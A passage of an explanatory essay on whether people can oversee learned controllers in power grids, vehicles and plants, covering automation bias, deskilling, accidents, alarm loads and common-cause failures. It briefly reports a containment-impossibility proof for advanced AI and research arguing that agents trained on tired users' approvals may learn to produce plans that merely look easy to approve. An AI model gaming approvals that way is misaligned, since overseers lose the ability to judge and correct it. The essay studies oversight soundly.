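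Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, note that researchers in artificial life have built many systems that perform tasks with no apparent model. They show that whenever a system regulates something successfully, an observer can still interpret it as holding beliefs about its surroundings and updating them, although those beliefs may be trivial.

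In 1976, Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham proved a firmer result of this kind in control theory, the internal model principle for linear systems. To remove all lasting error even when the plant's properties drift somewhat, a controller must contain a copy of whatever generates the disturbance. For a constant disturbance, such as a steady extra leak from the tank, that copy is the integral term of the PID rule. It models only the constancy of the disturbance, not the tank.

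These theorems concern the responses, information and structure that a regulator needs. They do not show that a person must understand a controller's inner workings to oversee it. They also do not require the regulator to be a person, so another machine could supply the variety that a supervisor lacks. The premise about working models rests on the accident record, and the mathematics mainly adds that a regulator's responses and information limit how much it can control.

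### The case that understanding is not required

The philosopher Alex John London argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that medicine has long managed without the kind of explanation that people now demand of AI. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they still do not fully know why lithium stabilizes mood. London argued that when knowledge of causes is incomplete, verifying that a method is accurate can matter more than explaining how it gets its results.

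A convincing explanation can also mislead. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are a warning sign of sudden death, so doctors gave patients drugs to suppress these heartbeats. In a large American trial of the late 1980s, two of the drugs did suppress them, but more patients died on the drugs than on a placebo.

The comparison with medicine is weaker for controllers than for diagnosis. Researchers can test a diagnostic model on stored cases with known answers, but a controller's actions change the plant and determine which situations it meets next. Records from one controller therefore cannot fully show what another would have done, and a small error can create conditions that lead to larger ones. Engineers also retrain controllers and modify plants, whereas a drug stays the same molecule after its trial. London's argument still holds if the verification covers the version in use and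 the conditions of use, which is difficult to achieve.

Maya Krishnan argues in *Against Interpretability* (2020) that "interpretable" has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, and that people usually want interpretability for the sake of another goal, such as justifying a decision or preventing discrimination. She thinks they should pursue that goal directly, since an explanation is only one way to reach it. In a plant, the goals might be to prevent a flood, notice a failing sensor and learn from an accident. An overflow pipe can prevent the flood, and a second sensor can reveal that the first is failing, without anyone understanding how the controller works.

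Accidents are harder to learn from when investigators cannot tell why a controller acted as it did. If it wrongly opened a valve, they can forbid that action in that situation, but they will not know which other situations would cause the same error. Krishnan's approach works best for dangers that somebody has already thought of. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, rejects the choice between understanding and performance, arguing that readable models can often perform as well as opaque ones.

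Barrett and colleagues remark that people and AI systems both rely on very large neural networks that are "somewhat inscrutable black boxes", and that a chief executive still manages to direct an organisation of thousands. They also say that the analogy has limits, among them the speed of AI. A plant manager can hand over a shift without knowing how the operator's brain works, but the two share a great deal, including a sense of what an emergency is, and the manager can question the operator about a case that has not happened yet. People also tend to make different mistakes, whereas copies of one network make the same mistake at the same time.

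Wood and Rebera accept that large models are opaque but think people can use them responsibly if they have good judgement, experience and minimal knowledge of what the system does. They imagine a security system that flags an unarmed person as a threat. A guard looks at the video, sees no weapon and does nothing. The guard can do this without understanding the model, but needs time and a separate view of the facts. Wood and Rebera then put the same recogniser in an autonomous weapon beyond the range of its operator's radio, where the guard's judgement can't help. A plant operator can do what the guard did only if the instruments give evidence independent of the controller and the process leaves time to check it.

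Engineering itself offers perhaps the best argument against requiring full understanding. Robust control is the branch of control theory that designs one controller to work for every plant within a stated range, because engineers never know a real plant exactly. For a linear plant, let w be the largest relative error of the model at a given frequency. Let T be the size of the swings in the output when the target swings by one unit at that frequency. If the loop is stable for the model, it is also stable for every plant in the range as long as

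|w · T| < 1

at every frequency. Where the model may be wrong by 50%, T must stay below 2. Where it may be wrong by 400%, as can happen with fast vibrations, T must stay below a quarter, so the engineer makes the controller respond only weakly there. The engineer never learns which plant in the range is the real one.

Robust control treats the plant as uncertain and the controller as known. A learned controller reverses this, but the mathematics does not depend on which part is uncertain. Similar proofs apply if an engineer can establish a limit on how strongly the network responds to its inputs, and if that limit holds for the real system. Robust control therefore lets people work without understanding the mechanism, but only if they know reliable bounds on its behavior.

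### Does undecidability bear on a controller?

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), by Manuel Alfonseca, Manuel Cebrian and colleagues, offers a proof that no one can reliably contain advanced AI. Suppose a procedure could always correctly determine whether running any given program on a given input would harm people. For any program, one could write a second that runs the first and then does something harmful. The second program causes harm exactly when the first one finishes. The procedure could therefore determine whether any given program ever finishes, which Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do.

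The proof is about a method that must work for every possible program, but a controller with a fixed task is a single program of a very restricted kind. The tank network does a fixed amount of arithmetic, outputs a voltage and stops. Even if each of its three inputs had 4,096 possible values, as with a common type of digital sensor, a graphics processor could compute every output in a few minutes.

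Checking every output of a controller does not show whether the tank will ever overflow, because that also depends on how the tank behaves over an unlimited time. For some mathematical models that combine continuous motion with switching, computer scientists have proved that no general method can answer such questions. This limit applies equally to rules written by engineers and learned rules, so it gives no special reason to distrust opaque controllers. Engineers work around it by asking about a limited period, making cautious approximations, or choosing designs for which a proof succeeds. They can also reject any controller they cannot show to be safe, though this sometimes means rejecting a harmless one.

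A controller that steers by camera has too many possible inputs to check one by one, but this is a problem of size, not undecidability. Undecidability is closer to being a practical concern for AI agents that write and run their own programs, such as those that may soon assist grid planners. Even then, a fixed limit on the settings an agent can change applies no matter what program it runs.

### Which premises are empirical?

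Inventories like the one New York has ordered could track adoption if utilities list AI systems that only give advice separately from those that exercise control. The claim that scale makes networks unreadable describes the present state of research, and better tools for examining networks could weaken it.

The premise about working models is partly conceptual and partly empirical. No experiment is needed to show that a person who cannot tell a dangerous state from a safe one cannot oversee a controller. Experiments could test whether the person must also know how the controller works internally. Researchers could compare how many faults supervisors catch when they know the mechanism and when they know only the controller's limits and track record.

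Whether the limits of human attention matter depends on the plant. People have time to check an action on the slow column at Yokkaichi, but not on the fusion machine in Lausanne. An operator can also measure how disruptive it would be to withdraw the controller, by switching it off on a quiet day and seeing how well the staff run the plant.

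## Can a human supervisor catch a learned controller's mistakes?

To catch a controller's mistake, a supervisor has to notice that something is wrong, diagnose it, decide on a remedy and carry it out before damage occurs. The last time to decide (the deadline minus the remedy's lead time) limits the first three steps. A rescue is possible only if

time to notice + time to diagnose + time to decide ≤ deadline − lead time − time of the mistake

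In the earlier example, an overloaded power line had a deadline of 14:30 and a remedy that takes 20 minutes. If a learned controller caused the overload at 14:00, the operator would have until 14:10, or ten minutes, for all three steps. If the alarm sounded at 14:06, the operator would have four minutes. A second remedy that works in five minutes would move the last time to decide to 14:25, so the operator's margin depends on the available remedies as well as the fault. Mussi and colleagues add that operators need to know which remedies they can use at that moment, since some equipment needs a pause before it can switch again.

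A supervisor needs more than time. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) lists four requirements for an effective overseer: the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a risk, self-control (which an exhausted or drunk person lacks) and the motivation to do the job properly. An off switch provides the power to intervene, but the other three are harder to provide, and automation can erode them.

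### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this erosion in process plants and cockpits in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She observed that designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. Usually the operator must watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

Even a highly motivated person can keep effective visual attention on a display where little happens for only about half an hour. An alarm therefore has to detect problems, but then someone has to notice if the alarm fails. Some plants make operators keep a log so that they look at the instruments, but people can write down numbers without taking them in. The controller can also hide a fault by compensating for it. If the tank in the earlier example springs a slowly growing leak, the controller pumps harder to keep the level at 6 centimetres, and the level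 gauge shows nothing unusual until the pump reaches full power.

To diagnose a fault, an operator has to understand the plant's current state, which takes time. Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants might come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who takes over suddenly from an automatic system has to act without that understanding.

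Skill also fades without use. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level with a few well-timed actions, while a beginner makes it swing above and below the target. An expert who has only watched for years may have become a beginner again, and will have to take over when something is wrong with the plant and controlling it takes more skill than usual. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, and that the next generation of operators would not have those skills.

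Bainbridge's most serious objection is that a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, then asks the operator to check those decisions. The operator cannot follow the calculation in real time and can judge only whether the result looks acceptable. Bainbridge was thinking of computers with fully specified rules, which an engineer could at least check afterwards. A learned controller may have no written rule to check against. If operators must monitor the details of decisions, she argued, the computer has to use methods and a pace they can follow, even if that makes it less efficient.

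### What experiments have measured

Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues at the University of Western Australia tested how quickly people take over from automation in simulated air traffic control (*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, 2025). They gave 204 students three half-hour sessions in which pairs of aircraft sometimes headed for a conflict. For half the students, the automation only highlighted aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths, while for the others it resolved the conflicts itself. Both versions missed the same 6 of the 30 conflicts, which the students had to find and resolve.

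Students with the more automated version took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the conflicts that the automation had missed, but they did not resolve significantly fewer of them. That delay matters little to a grid operator with ten minutes to spare, but it would use up all the time a driver has.

The students rated their workload and fatigue every three minutes on a ten-point scale. When a student's workload rating rose one point above their own average, the odds of resolving a missed conflict fell by a factor of 1.75. For fatigue, the factor was 1.4. Several findings from the group's earlier experiment did not recur, including that higher trust slowed people down, so these measures are not yet a reliable guide for managing a control room. The automation failed in one conflict out of five, far more often than real equipment does. Supervisors of real equipment therefore have less reason to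 stay alert and get less practice at taking over.

A study of professionals would be better evidence, but the TenneT trial gave its eight senior grid operators no bad advice to catch. The clearest figures on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, come from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build the radiologists' confidence, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

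In one experiment, the share of mammograms that inexperienced radiologists rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% when the AI's suggestion was wrong. Among very experienced radiologists, it fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The radiologists could check the suggestion against the image, just as the guard in Wood and Rebera's example could check an AI's warning against the video. The experiment suggests that people who have already seen a machine's answer often miss its mistakes, even when they have independent evidence. It does not show how often this happens in clinics, because the researchers simulated the AI and chose its error rate.

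The evidence on lost skill is also medical, and it conflicts. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (*The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI tool that marks suspicious growths on the screen during bowel examinations. The tool was active only on certain days, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after.

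Before the tool arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations. After it arrived, they found one in 22.4% of 648 examinations done without it. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The study was not randomized, and the later group was slightly younger and included more men, so differences between the patients may explain part of the drop. The researchers still found a drop after adjusting for age and sex.

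A Norwegian trial, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before the AI period and 27.2% after it, a difference that could easily be chance. The seven less experienced doctors did better while they had the tool. Once it was gone, they did neither better nor worse than before the AI period, after adjustment for differences between patients.

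The two studies used different measures, so they can be compared only roughly. In the Polish study, the odds of finding an adenoma fell by 31%. For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the confidence interval extends to a fall of 24%, so a loss as large as the Polish estimate is unlikely, but a smaller one is possible. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both studies, told Scientific American that deskilling needs to be confirmed and has no established remedy.

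Both groups of doctors still steered the instrument and searched the bowel themselves. The operators at Yokkaichi have handed over the whole task of setting two valves, so their loss of skill could be larger. The company could measure it by having them run the column by hand for a few shifts.

### Two accidents

Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in the Java Sea on 29 October 2018 and near Ejere, Ethiopia, on 10 March 2019, killed a total of 346 people. In both, a flight control function called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty sensor reading. MCAS followed a rule that engineers had written and could read, so it was not a learned controller, but it was opaque to the pilots because Boeing had left it out of their training.

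According to Flying, Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise an MCAS fault as runaway trim, a familiar problem in which the motor that adjusts the tail keeps running. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which took part in both accident investigations, examined this assumption in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). The fault also set off several other warnings at once, and the safety assessment had not considered their combined effect. The board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, told reporters that "we saw in these two accidents that the crews did not react" as Boeing and the regulator had assumed, according to AVweb.

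The crews noticed at once that something was wrong, so the main failure was in diagnosis. The second crew got further. According to Ethiopia's preliminary report, they cut power to the trim motor, the correct response to runaway trim, but could not then move the trim by hand. Better disclosure and training would have addressed much of this, but would not do the same for a neural network that even its designers cannot interpret. The accidents still show that a claim such as "the operator will recognise the fault within seconds" is an engineering assumption. The NTSB called for better methods of checking such assumptions during certification.

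The second case involved a system with learned parts. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's self-driving unit struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, according to Smart Cities Dive. The software never classified her as a pedestrian and kept switching its classification between vehicle, bicycle and "other". Each change reset its record of her movement, so it did not predict that she would cross the car's path. It recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact.

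Uber's developers had disabled the system's emergency braking because it behaved erratically, so the car began only a gentle slowdown. *Blind Spot*, an account from DeepLearning.AI, says that the system alerted the safety driver a second later, about 0.2 seconds before impact. At 40 miles per hour, the car would have needed about 23 metres to stop under hard braking on a dry road, and it covered that distance in 1.3 seconds. To stop in time, the driver would have had to decide to brake more than a second before the alert.

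The driver could have prevented the crash only by watching the road, but she was watching a video on her phone. She had been driving for about 19 minutes, less than the half hour Bainbridge gives as the limit of attention. In its final report (2019), the NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's weak supervision of its drivers and its lack of measures against complacency among the contributing factors. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber had cut the crew from two people to one less than five months before the crash, and that its self-driving unit had no formal safety plan.

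In Tempe, oversight failed at the first step, which is noticing the problem. The driver did not need to know how the network classified objects, because seeing a person in the road was enough reason to intervene. Not all of the software's faults came from opaque learning. The software discarded its record of an object's movement each time it reclassified the object, a design choice that an engineer could find and change. Uber did change the software after the crash.

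### Rare mistakes and many alarms

Alarms relieve people of constant watching, but they work poorly when dangerous decisions are rare. Imagine a controller that makes 10,000 decisions in a shift, one of them unsafe. An alarm catches 99% of unsafe decisions and wrongly flags 1% of safe ones. In an average shift, it produces

true alarms: 1 × 0.99 ≈ 1

false alarms: 9,999 × 0.01 ≈ 100

About 101 alarms sound, and only about 1% of them are real. If the supervisor spends three minutes on each, checking them all takes about five hours of an eight-hour shift. A supervisor who dismissed every alarm unread would be right 99 times in 100 but would let every unsafe decision through.

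Making the alarm more sensitive would hardly help, because even at 100% detection the supervisor would face just as many false alarms. If engineers instead cut the false-alarm rate to 0.1%, the supervisor would get about 11 alarms a shift, spend 33 minutes on them and find that one in 11 was real. That rate is hard to achieve for a controller whose unsafe decisions look much like its safe ones.

Even a perfect supervisor would miss the unsafe decisions that trigger no alarm, in this case about one every hundred shifts. A supervisor who correctly identifies 80% of the real alarms would stop about 79% of all unsafe decisions (0.99 × 0.8). These figures treat each alarm as a separate event, but real alarms tend to arrive together during a disturbance, when the supervisor has the least time for each.

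### When oversight exists only on paper

Critics conclude from evidence like this that human supervision often reassures people without making them safer. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), technology policy scholar Ben Green reviewed 41 policies and argued that people cannot perform the oversight these policies require, and that requiring it anyway gives faulty algorithms undeserved legitimacy. He wanted agencies to show that oversight works before they rely on it. Green studied government decisions about people, such as those in courts and welfare offices, but the same problem can arise in a control room if a manager justifies using a risky controller on the grounds that an operator supervises it.

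Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, use the term "fictional human oversight" for cases where a reviewer is present but cannot in practice judge independently, perhaps because they lack time, expertise, evidence or authority. They also point out that a high approval rate could mean either that the system is good or that reviewers have stopped checking. The paper offers a framework and does not estimate how common the problem is.

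Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) make the strongest version of the criticism in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, where they argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". They discuss software agents that repeatedly ask a user for permission to continue. Users tire of the requests and approve them less carefully, and they lose practice at the work they are supposed to judge. If developers then train the agent on those approvals, it may learn to produce plans that look easy to approve. The same could happen in a plant if engineers treated every setting that a tired operator accepted as an example of good control.

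Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that people evaluate the results a search engine returns, but have to authorise an agent's actions while a plan is already under way. Their evidence comes largely from programmers, writers and doctors, and includes self-reports of lost concentration. The Norwegian trial is a reason to doubt that the decline is inevitable, at least over months and for people who keep practising most of the task.

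### Can better design rescue supervision?

The critics themselves propose many improvements, so the dispute is partly about whether organisations will pay for them. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people record their own judgement before they see the machine's, which would address the weakness in the mammogram experiment, where people saw the machine's suggestion first. They also recommend breaks, rotation between tasks, regular work without AI, and an overseer who gains nothing from approving an action. Another proposal is to explain the controller's decisions better, though whether that helps is a separate question.

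Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that is impractical. At Yokkaichi, where conventional control is still available, an hour of manual operation would use some extra steam. Operators may welcome the chance to run the plant manually. Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present at night to stop operators switching the process to manual. Simulators cannot reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so she wanted training to teach general strategies rather than set responses. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may require the greatest investment in training.

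Organisations can also test their supervisors by planting known errors and counting how many they catch, as Mitchell and colleagues and Kasneci and Kasneci propose. Bainbridge warned against artificially increasing the rate of computer failures, because operators would stop trusting the system. A plant can avoid most of this problem, and the danger of a real unsafe action, by putting the errors in a simulator or among recommendations that an interlock would block. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, which managers could misuse to rate staff.

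Another approach is to assign people only the decisions they have time to make. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, would let machines with built-in limits balance electrical loads within milliseconds, since people are too slow. They would require a person's approval for restoring service after a failure, where a mistake could cause serious harm. In a crisis, people would set the machine's goals and limits. This division makes better use of human judgement, but the fast decisions then need protection that does not depend on a supervisor. Bainbridge had already argued that engineers should not build a plant that can fail within seconds if they cannot provide a reliable automatic response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

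## What happens when many learned controllers share one infrastructure?

Wide adoption would put many learned controllers on the same grid, road network or water supply, creating problems that nobody can find by testing one controller alone. Controllers may disturb one another (coupling) or all fail at once for the same reason (common-cause failure). People may also come to depend on them so heavily that switching them off is no longer practical, even though the switch still works.

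### Controllers that disturb one another

Suppose several controllers measure the same voltage, and each tries to remove half of any error at every step. One controller halves the error each time, and two remove it at once. If N controllers each correct a fraction k of the error e, and none allows for the others, then

next error = (1 − N · k) · e

The error dies away only if N · k lies between 0 and 2. With k at 0.5, three controllers overshoot but settle, four oscillate forever, and with five each swing is 50% larger than the last. Each of the five would pass a test on its own. An engineer who can read k can do this calculation before connecting the fifth. For a neural network, the engineer has to estimate how strongly it responds, and do so again after each retraining.

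The best-known coupling failure happened in finance, on 6 May 2010. According to two US regulators' official reconstruction, reported in WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, a trader used an algorithm to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which track the S&P 500 share index. The algorithm sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. High-frequency trading firms bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them to each other, which raised the volume and made the algorithm sell faster. At 9%, the selling keeps accelerating if each contract sold triggers more than about eleven contracts of trading (1 ÷ 0.09).

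In the 2010 flash crash, the Dow Jones index fell by nearly 1,000 points before recovering to close 348 down, according to *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010). Prices began to recover after an automatic safeguard at the futures exchange halted E-mini trading for five seconds. US prosecutors later charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, and said his fake orders had contributed to the crash. The selling algorithm that regulators blamed followed a rule that fits in one sentence, so the crash is evidence about coupling between systems but not about learned or opaque ones.

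The evidence about learned systems comes only from simulations. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) gave language-model agents 77 scenarios in which several users compete for one resource: a computing budget, a queue for merging software changes, a clinic's calendar, or a shared order or booking. Either one agent served everyone, or each user had their own agent and the agents could message each other. Separate agents did worse for the group in all four settings. With the computing budget, teams of Claude Opus 5 agents achieved 30% of the best possible value, against 64% for a single Opus 5 coordinator. Agents were also more passive in larger teams. The share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen.

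Communication did not reliably help. In the orders and bookings, users' special requests were nearly always sent to the agent that completed the purchase, but they reached that agent's working context before it did so in only 47% to 67% of runs. In the clinic, better instructions raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%, so the loss from having many agents is not inevitable. None of these agents ran a pump or a breaker. The nearest equivalent in infrastructure would be planning agents at neighbouring grid companies that compete for capacity on the same line.

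### A cascade without AI

The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 shows how well operators can follow a fast cascade among conventional controllers. In findings published by the grid operators' association ENTSO-E, a 49-member panel attributed the blackout to many interacting factors and named no learned controller among them.

The problem was high voltage. Alternating-current grids carry reactive power, which flows back and forth without doing useful work, and equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage nearby. Many Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed it in fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. When their output fell, they absorbed less and the voltage rose. Other plants then disconnected to protect themselves, which raised the voltage further. The times below come from ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) and Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*.

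| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03–12:22 | Two episodes of oscillation; operators damp them by cutting exports and reconnecting lines, which raises the voltage |
| 12:32:00 | Voltage starts to climb as renewable plants reduce output |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, with the loss of 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz disconnect (727 MW) |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Plants in several provinces disconnect (928 MW) |
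| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France fails |

Operators had 57 seconds from when the voltage began to climb until the first large disconnection, and another 22 before the two countries began to fall out of step. Shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, could lower the voltage, but about 42% of Spain's reactor capacity was disconnected at 12:32. Operators had switched some of it off minutes earlier, when the oscillations pulled the voltage down, and reconnecting it by hand took longer than they had. Automatic defences worked as designed, but engineers had built them mainly to handle a shortage of generation.

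Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), instead emphasizes the role of certain power stations. It maintains that its reactors worked correctly and that such static equipment cannot replace the dynamic voltage control those stations had to provide. The panel found fault with both the manual switching and the power stations, and assigned no liability.

People could not keep up with this cascade even though the controllers followed readable rules, so making every controller readable would not be enough to keep people in charge of a grid. The panel wants more automation, including reactors that switch without an operator. Readable rules did help afterwards. Investigators took almost eleven months, but they could name the settings at fault, such as protection thresholds below the required limits. Engineers can now change those settings, which they could not do with a neural network because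 it has no such settings.

### One cause, many failures

Engineers install backups because two independent devices seldom fail together. If each fails once in 1,000 demands, both should fail once in a million. Now let a fraction β of each device's failures come from a cause that hits both:

P(both fail) ≈ β · p + ((1 − β) · p)²

With p at 0.001 and β at 10%, the result is about one in 10,000, a hundred times higher than if the failures were independent. Two copies of one network that read the same sensors have a β close to 100% for any error that comes from training, so the second copy hardly protects against such errors.

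The same problem can cross company boundaries. Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) warn in *SoK*, a review from Australia's national science agency, that one compromised model or supplier could affect many infrastructure operators at once. They also say there is little empirical evidence on how AI failures spread between systems.

A small experiment isolates the effect of shared inputs. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine language-model agents chose between services that could complete eight requests in all. Each agent's prompt included a number, which was either the same for the whole group or different for each agent. Both arrangements used the same collection of prompts and differed only in how the prompts were grouped. In two of the models, agents picked each service about as often under both arrangements, but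 groups with differing numbers left less capacity unused. Agents that look equally good individually can therefore do worse as a group because their choices coincide.

More than a hundred of Baidu's robotaxis froze at once in Wuhan on 31 March 2026. Some stopped on elevated roads, trapping passengers for up to two hours (Gioino, 2026, *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*). Police blamed a "system failure", according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). That could mean a server or a network link as easily as the learned driving software. The case shows a common-cause failure in a fleet that uses learned systems, but it doesn't establish that the learned software was at fault.

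### When switching off stops being an option

Dependence on learned controllers can grow while everything works. A company that has used a learned controller for years may not replace the operators who retire, or may stop stocking parts for the old control panel. Pendleton and colleagues fear the loss of chances to reverse course, which could happen this way without anyone deciding on it.

Staffing is one of the first places to look for problems, because companies plan it for failures that happen separately. If 1,000 vehicles each need one minute of human help an hour, about 17 people can handle the work. If a citywide event raises the need to six minutes per vehicle, the company suddenly needs 100 people.

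In December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's driverless cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions, but they sometimes sent requests for a person to confirm that it was safe to proceed. Waymo acknowledged in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that a spike in these requests caused a backlog, and that the delays added to the congestion. Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert, told Fortune (2025) that it looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. Mary Ellen Carroll, the city's emergency management director, complained that emergency workers, who had to move some of the vehicles themselves, were becoming "a default roadside assistance".

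Stopping is a reasonable fallback for one self-driving car that can't determine how to proceed, but hundreds of stopped cars can block a city. Waymo's cars appeared to stop in junctions and traffic lanes, so the law professor Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, wants the industry's standard on driving automation to set a minimum for what counts as a low-risk state.

Other infrastructure can still fall back on manual operation. When hackers attacked water systems in several US states in July 2026, some utilities took their systems offline and switched to manual mode (Lyngaas, 2026, *Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states has officials on edge*). This fallback was worse than normal service, and some utilities also had to tell residents to boil their water.

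### Are such accidents inevitable?

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that systems that are both complex and tightly coupled will have disasters however well people run them. Complexity, in his sense, means that small failures can combine in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot understand at the time. Tight coupling means that there is so little slack that one failure leads to the next before anyone can step in. Perrow called the resulting accidents normal because they follow from the system's structure, not because they are frequent. He doubted that more safety devices would solve the problem, since each adds new interactions.

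He also saw a dilemma for managers, because people on the spot must be free to improvise when unforeseen combinations arise, but tight coupling requires strict central procedures, and an organisation cannot easily have both.

A Berkeley group that included Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts found organisations that seemed to manage it. They studied air traffic control, a power company and US Navy aircraft carriers, all of which had far fewer serious accidents than expected. On the carriers, authority followed rank in quiet periods but moved to whoever had the expertise in busy ones, and even a junior sailor could stop a landing. Crews trained constantly and reported small errors before those errors could combine.

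Perrow's side can answer that few companies have a navy's budget for training, and that a few safe decades do not rule out a disaster. But Perrow's theory is hard to refute, because it predicts that accidents will inevitably happen, but not when. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested both views against close calls with US nuclear weapons and found that Perrow's fitted the record better.

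Sharma and Pursiainen apply Perrow's idea to AI in infrastructure, where they expect a local failure to spread mainly through electricity and telecommunications. The Berkeley group's answer would also be weaker if staff could not tell why a learned controller did something odd, because the organisations the group studied stayed safe partly by learning from small errors.

### Has a learned controller caused a large outage?

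As of early December 2026, no public investigation appears to have traced a large infrastructure outage to a learned controller. The officially investigated grid failures, including the Iberian blackout, have conventional explanations. ENTSO-E's *4 July 2025 grid incident in the Czech Republic* (2026) describes a broken wire that took out a high-voltage line, followed by an unexpected drop in generation and overloads elsewhere.

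In November 2026, a run of failures in the United States grounded flights and stopped cash machines, and officials had to counter speculation about "unchecked AI" (Kitson, 2026, *Old infrastructure, AI-driven fixes behind wave of US outages*). Wall Street and National Security Agency sources told Congress that AI models had found so many security flaws that organisations rushed out more patches at once than their old systems could handle, according to *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026). This explanation points to a shared cause that did not involve a learned controller. These are early accounts from the organisations affected, so they do not settle the cause of every outage.

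Few learned controllers yet act directly on shared infrastructure, so the clean record is only weak evidence of safety, and nobody can say from experience how often such controllers would fail together.

### Remedies and what they cost

Buying controllers from different suppliers makes them less likely to fail for the same reason, but the operator has to pay for integration, testing and maintenance more than once. The controllers may also be less independent than they appear. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran a million tests on each of 27 programs that different people had written to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Learned controllers from different suppliers may also fail together, since they may share a simulator, a dataset or an underlying model.

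Diversity can also make coordination harder. A single coordinator did better than separate agents in *Worse Together*, but on a real grid it would be another component whose failure affects everyone. Operators could instead keep separate controllers and agree on the order in which the controllers act, as some of the successful teams did.

Islanding divides a network into parts that can run alone, so that a cascade stops at the boundary. Each island then needs its own generation and reserves because it cannot draw on its neighbours. Islands are also hard to keep stable. After the Iberian blackout, several regions failed to restart by themselves and had to wait for power from neighbouring zones. The panel recommends realistic tests every three years of island operation and of restarting without outside power.

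Limits on the rate of change give people and slower equipment time to respond. If each of the five controllers in the earlier example may move the voltage by at most one unit per step, a small error still grows into a swing that doesn't die away, but the swing never exceeds three units. Such limits also slow the response to real emergencies. For a related reason, the Iberian panel wants power plants to change their output more smoothly, though this would give owners less freedom to follow market prices.

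Rehearsing the return to manual operation is the most direct protection against dependence. It takes staff time, reduces efficiency somewhat and adds a little risk while people practise. Where the process is too fast for people, as in the last minute before the Iberian collapse, staff have to rehearse returning to a simpler automatic controller instead. The panel also calls for joint restoration training at least every three years, and for voice links that keep working for 24 hours without public telecommunications, because phone failures slowed the recovery. A company that switches off its learned controllers one site at a time can run every drill with the same few experts, so it will not discover a shortage until all its sites need them at once.

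## Do explanations help people oversee an opaque system?

A post hoc explanation is an account of an opaque system's decision, produced afterwards by a separate method. Mussi and colleagues want AI in control rooms to help people understand its outputs and judge its limitations. Explanations seem suited to this purpose, but an explanation can misdescribe what the model did, or describe it accurately without helping anyone decide better. Researchers test for these two failures with different experiments, and an explanation that passes one kind of test may fail the other.

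### How the main methods work

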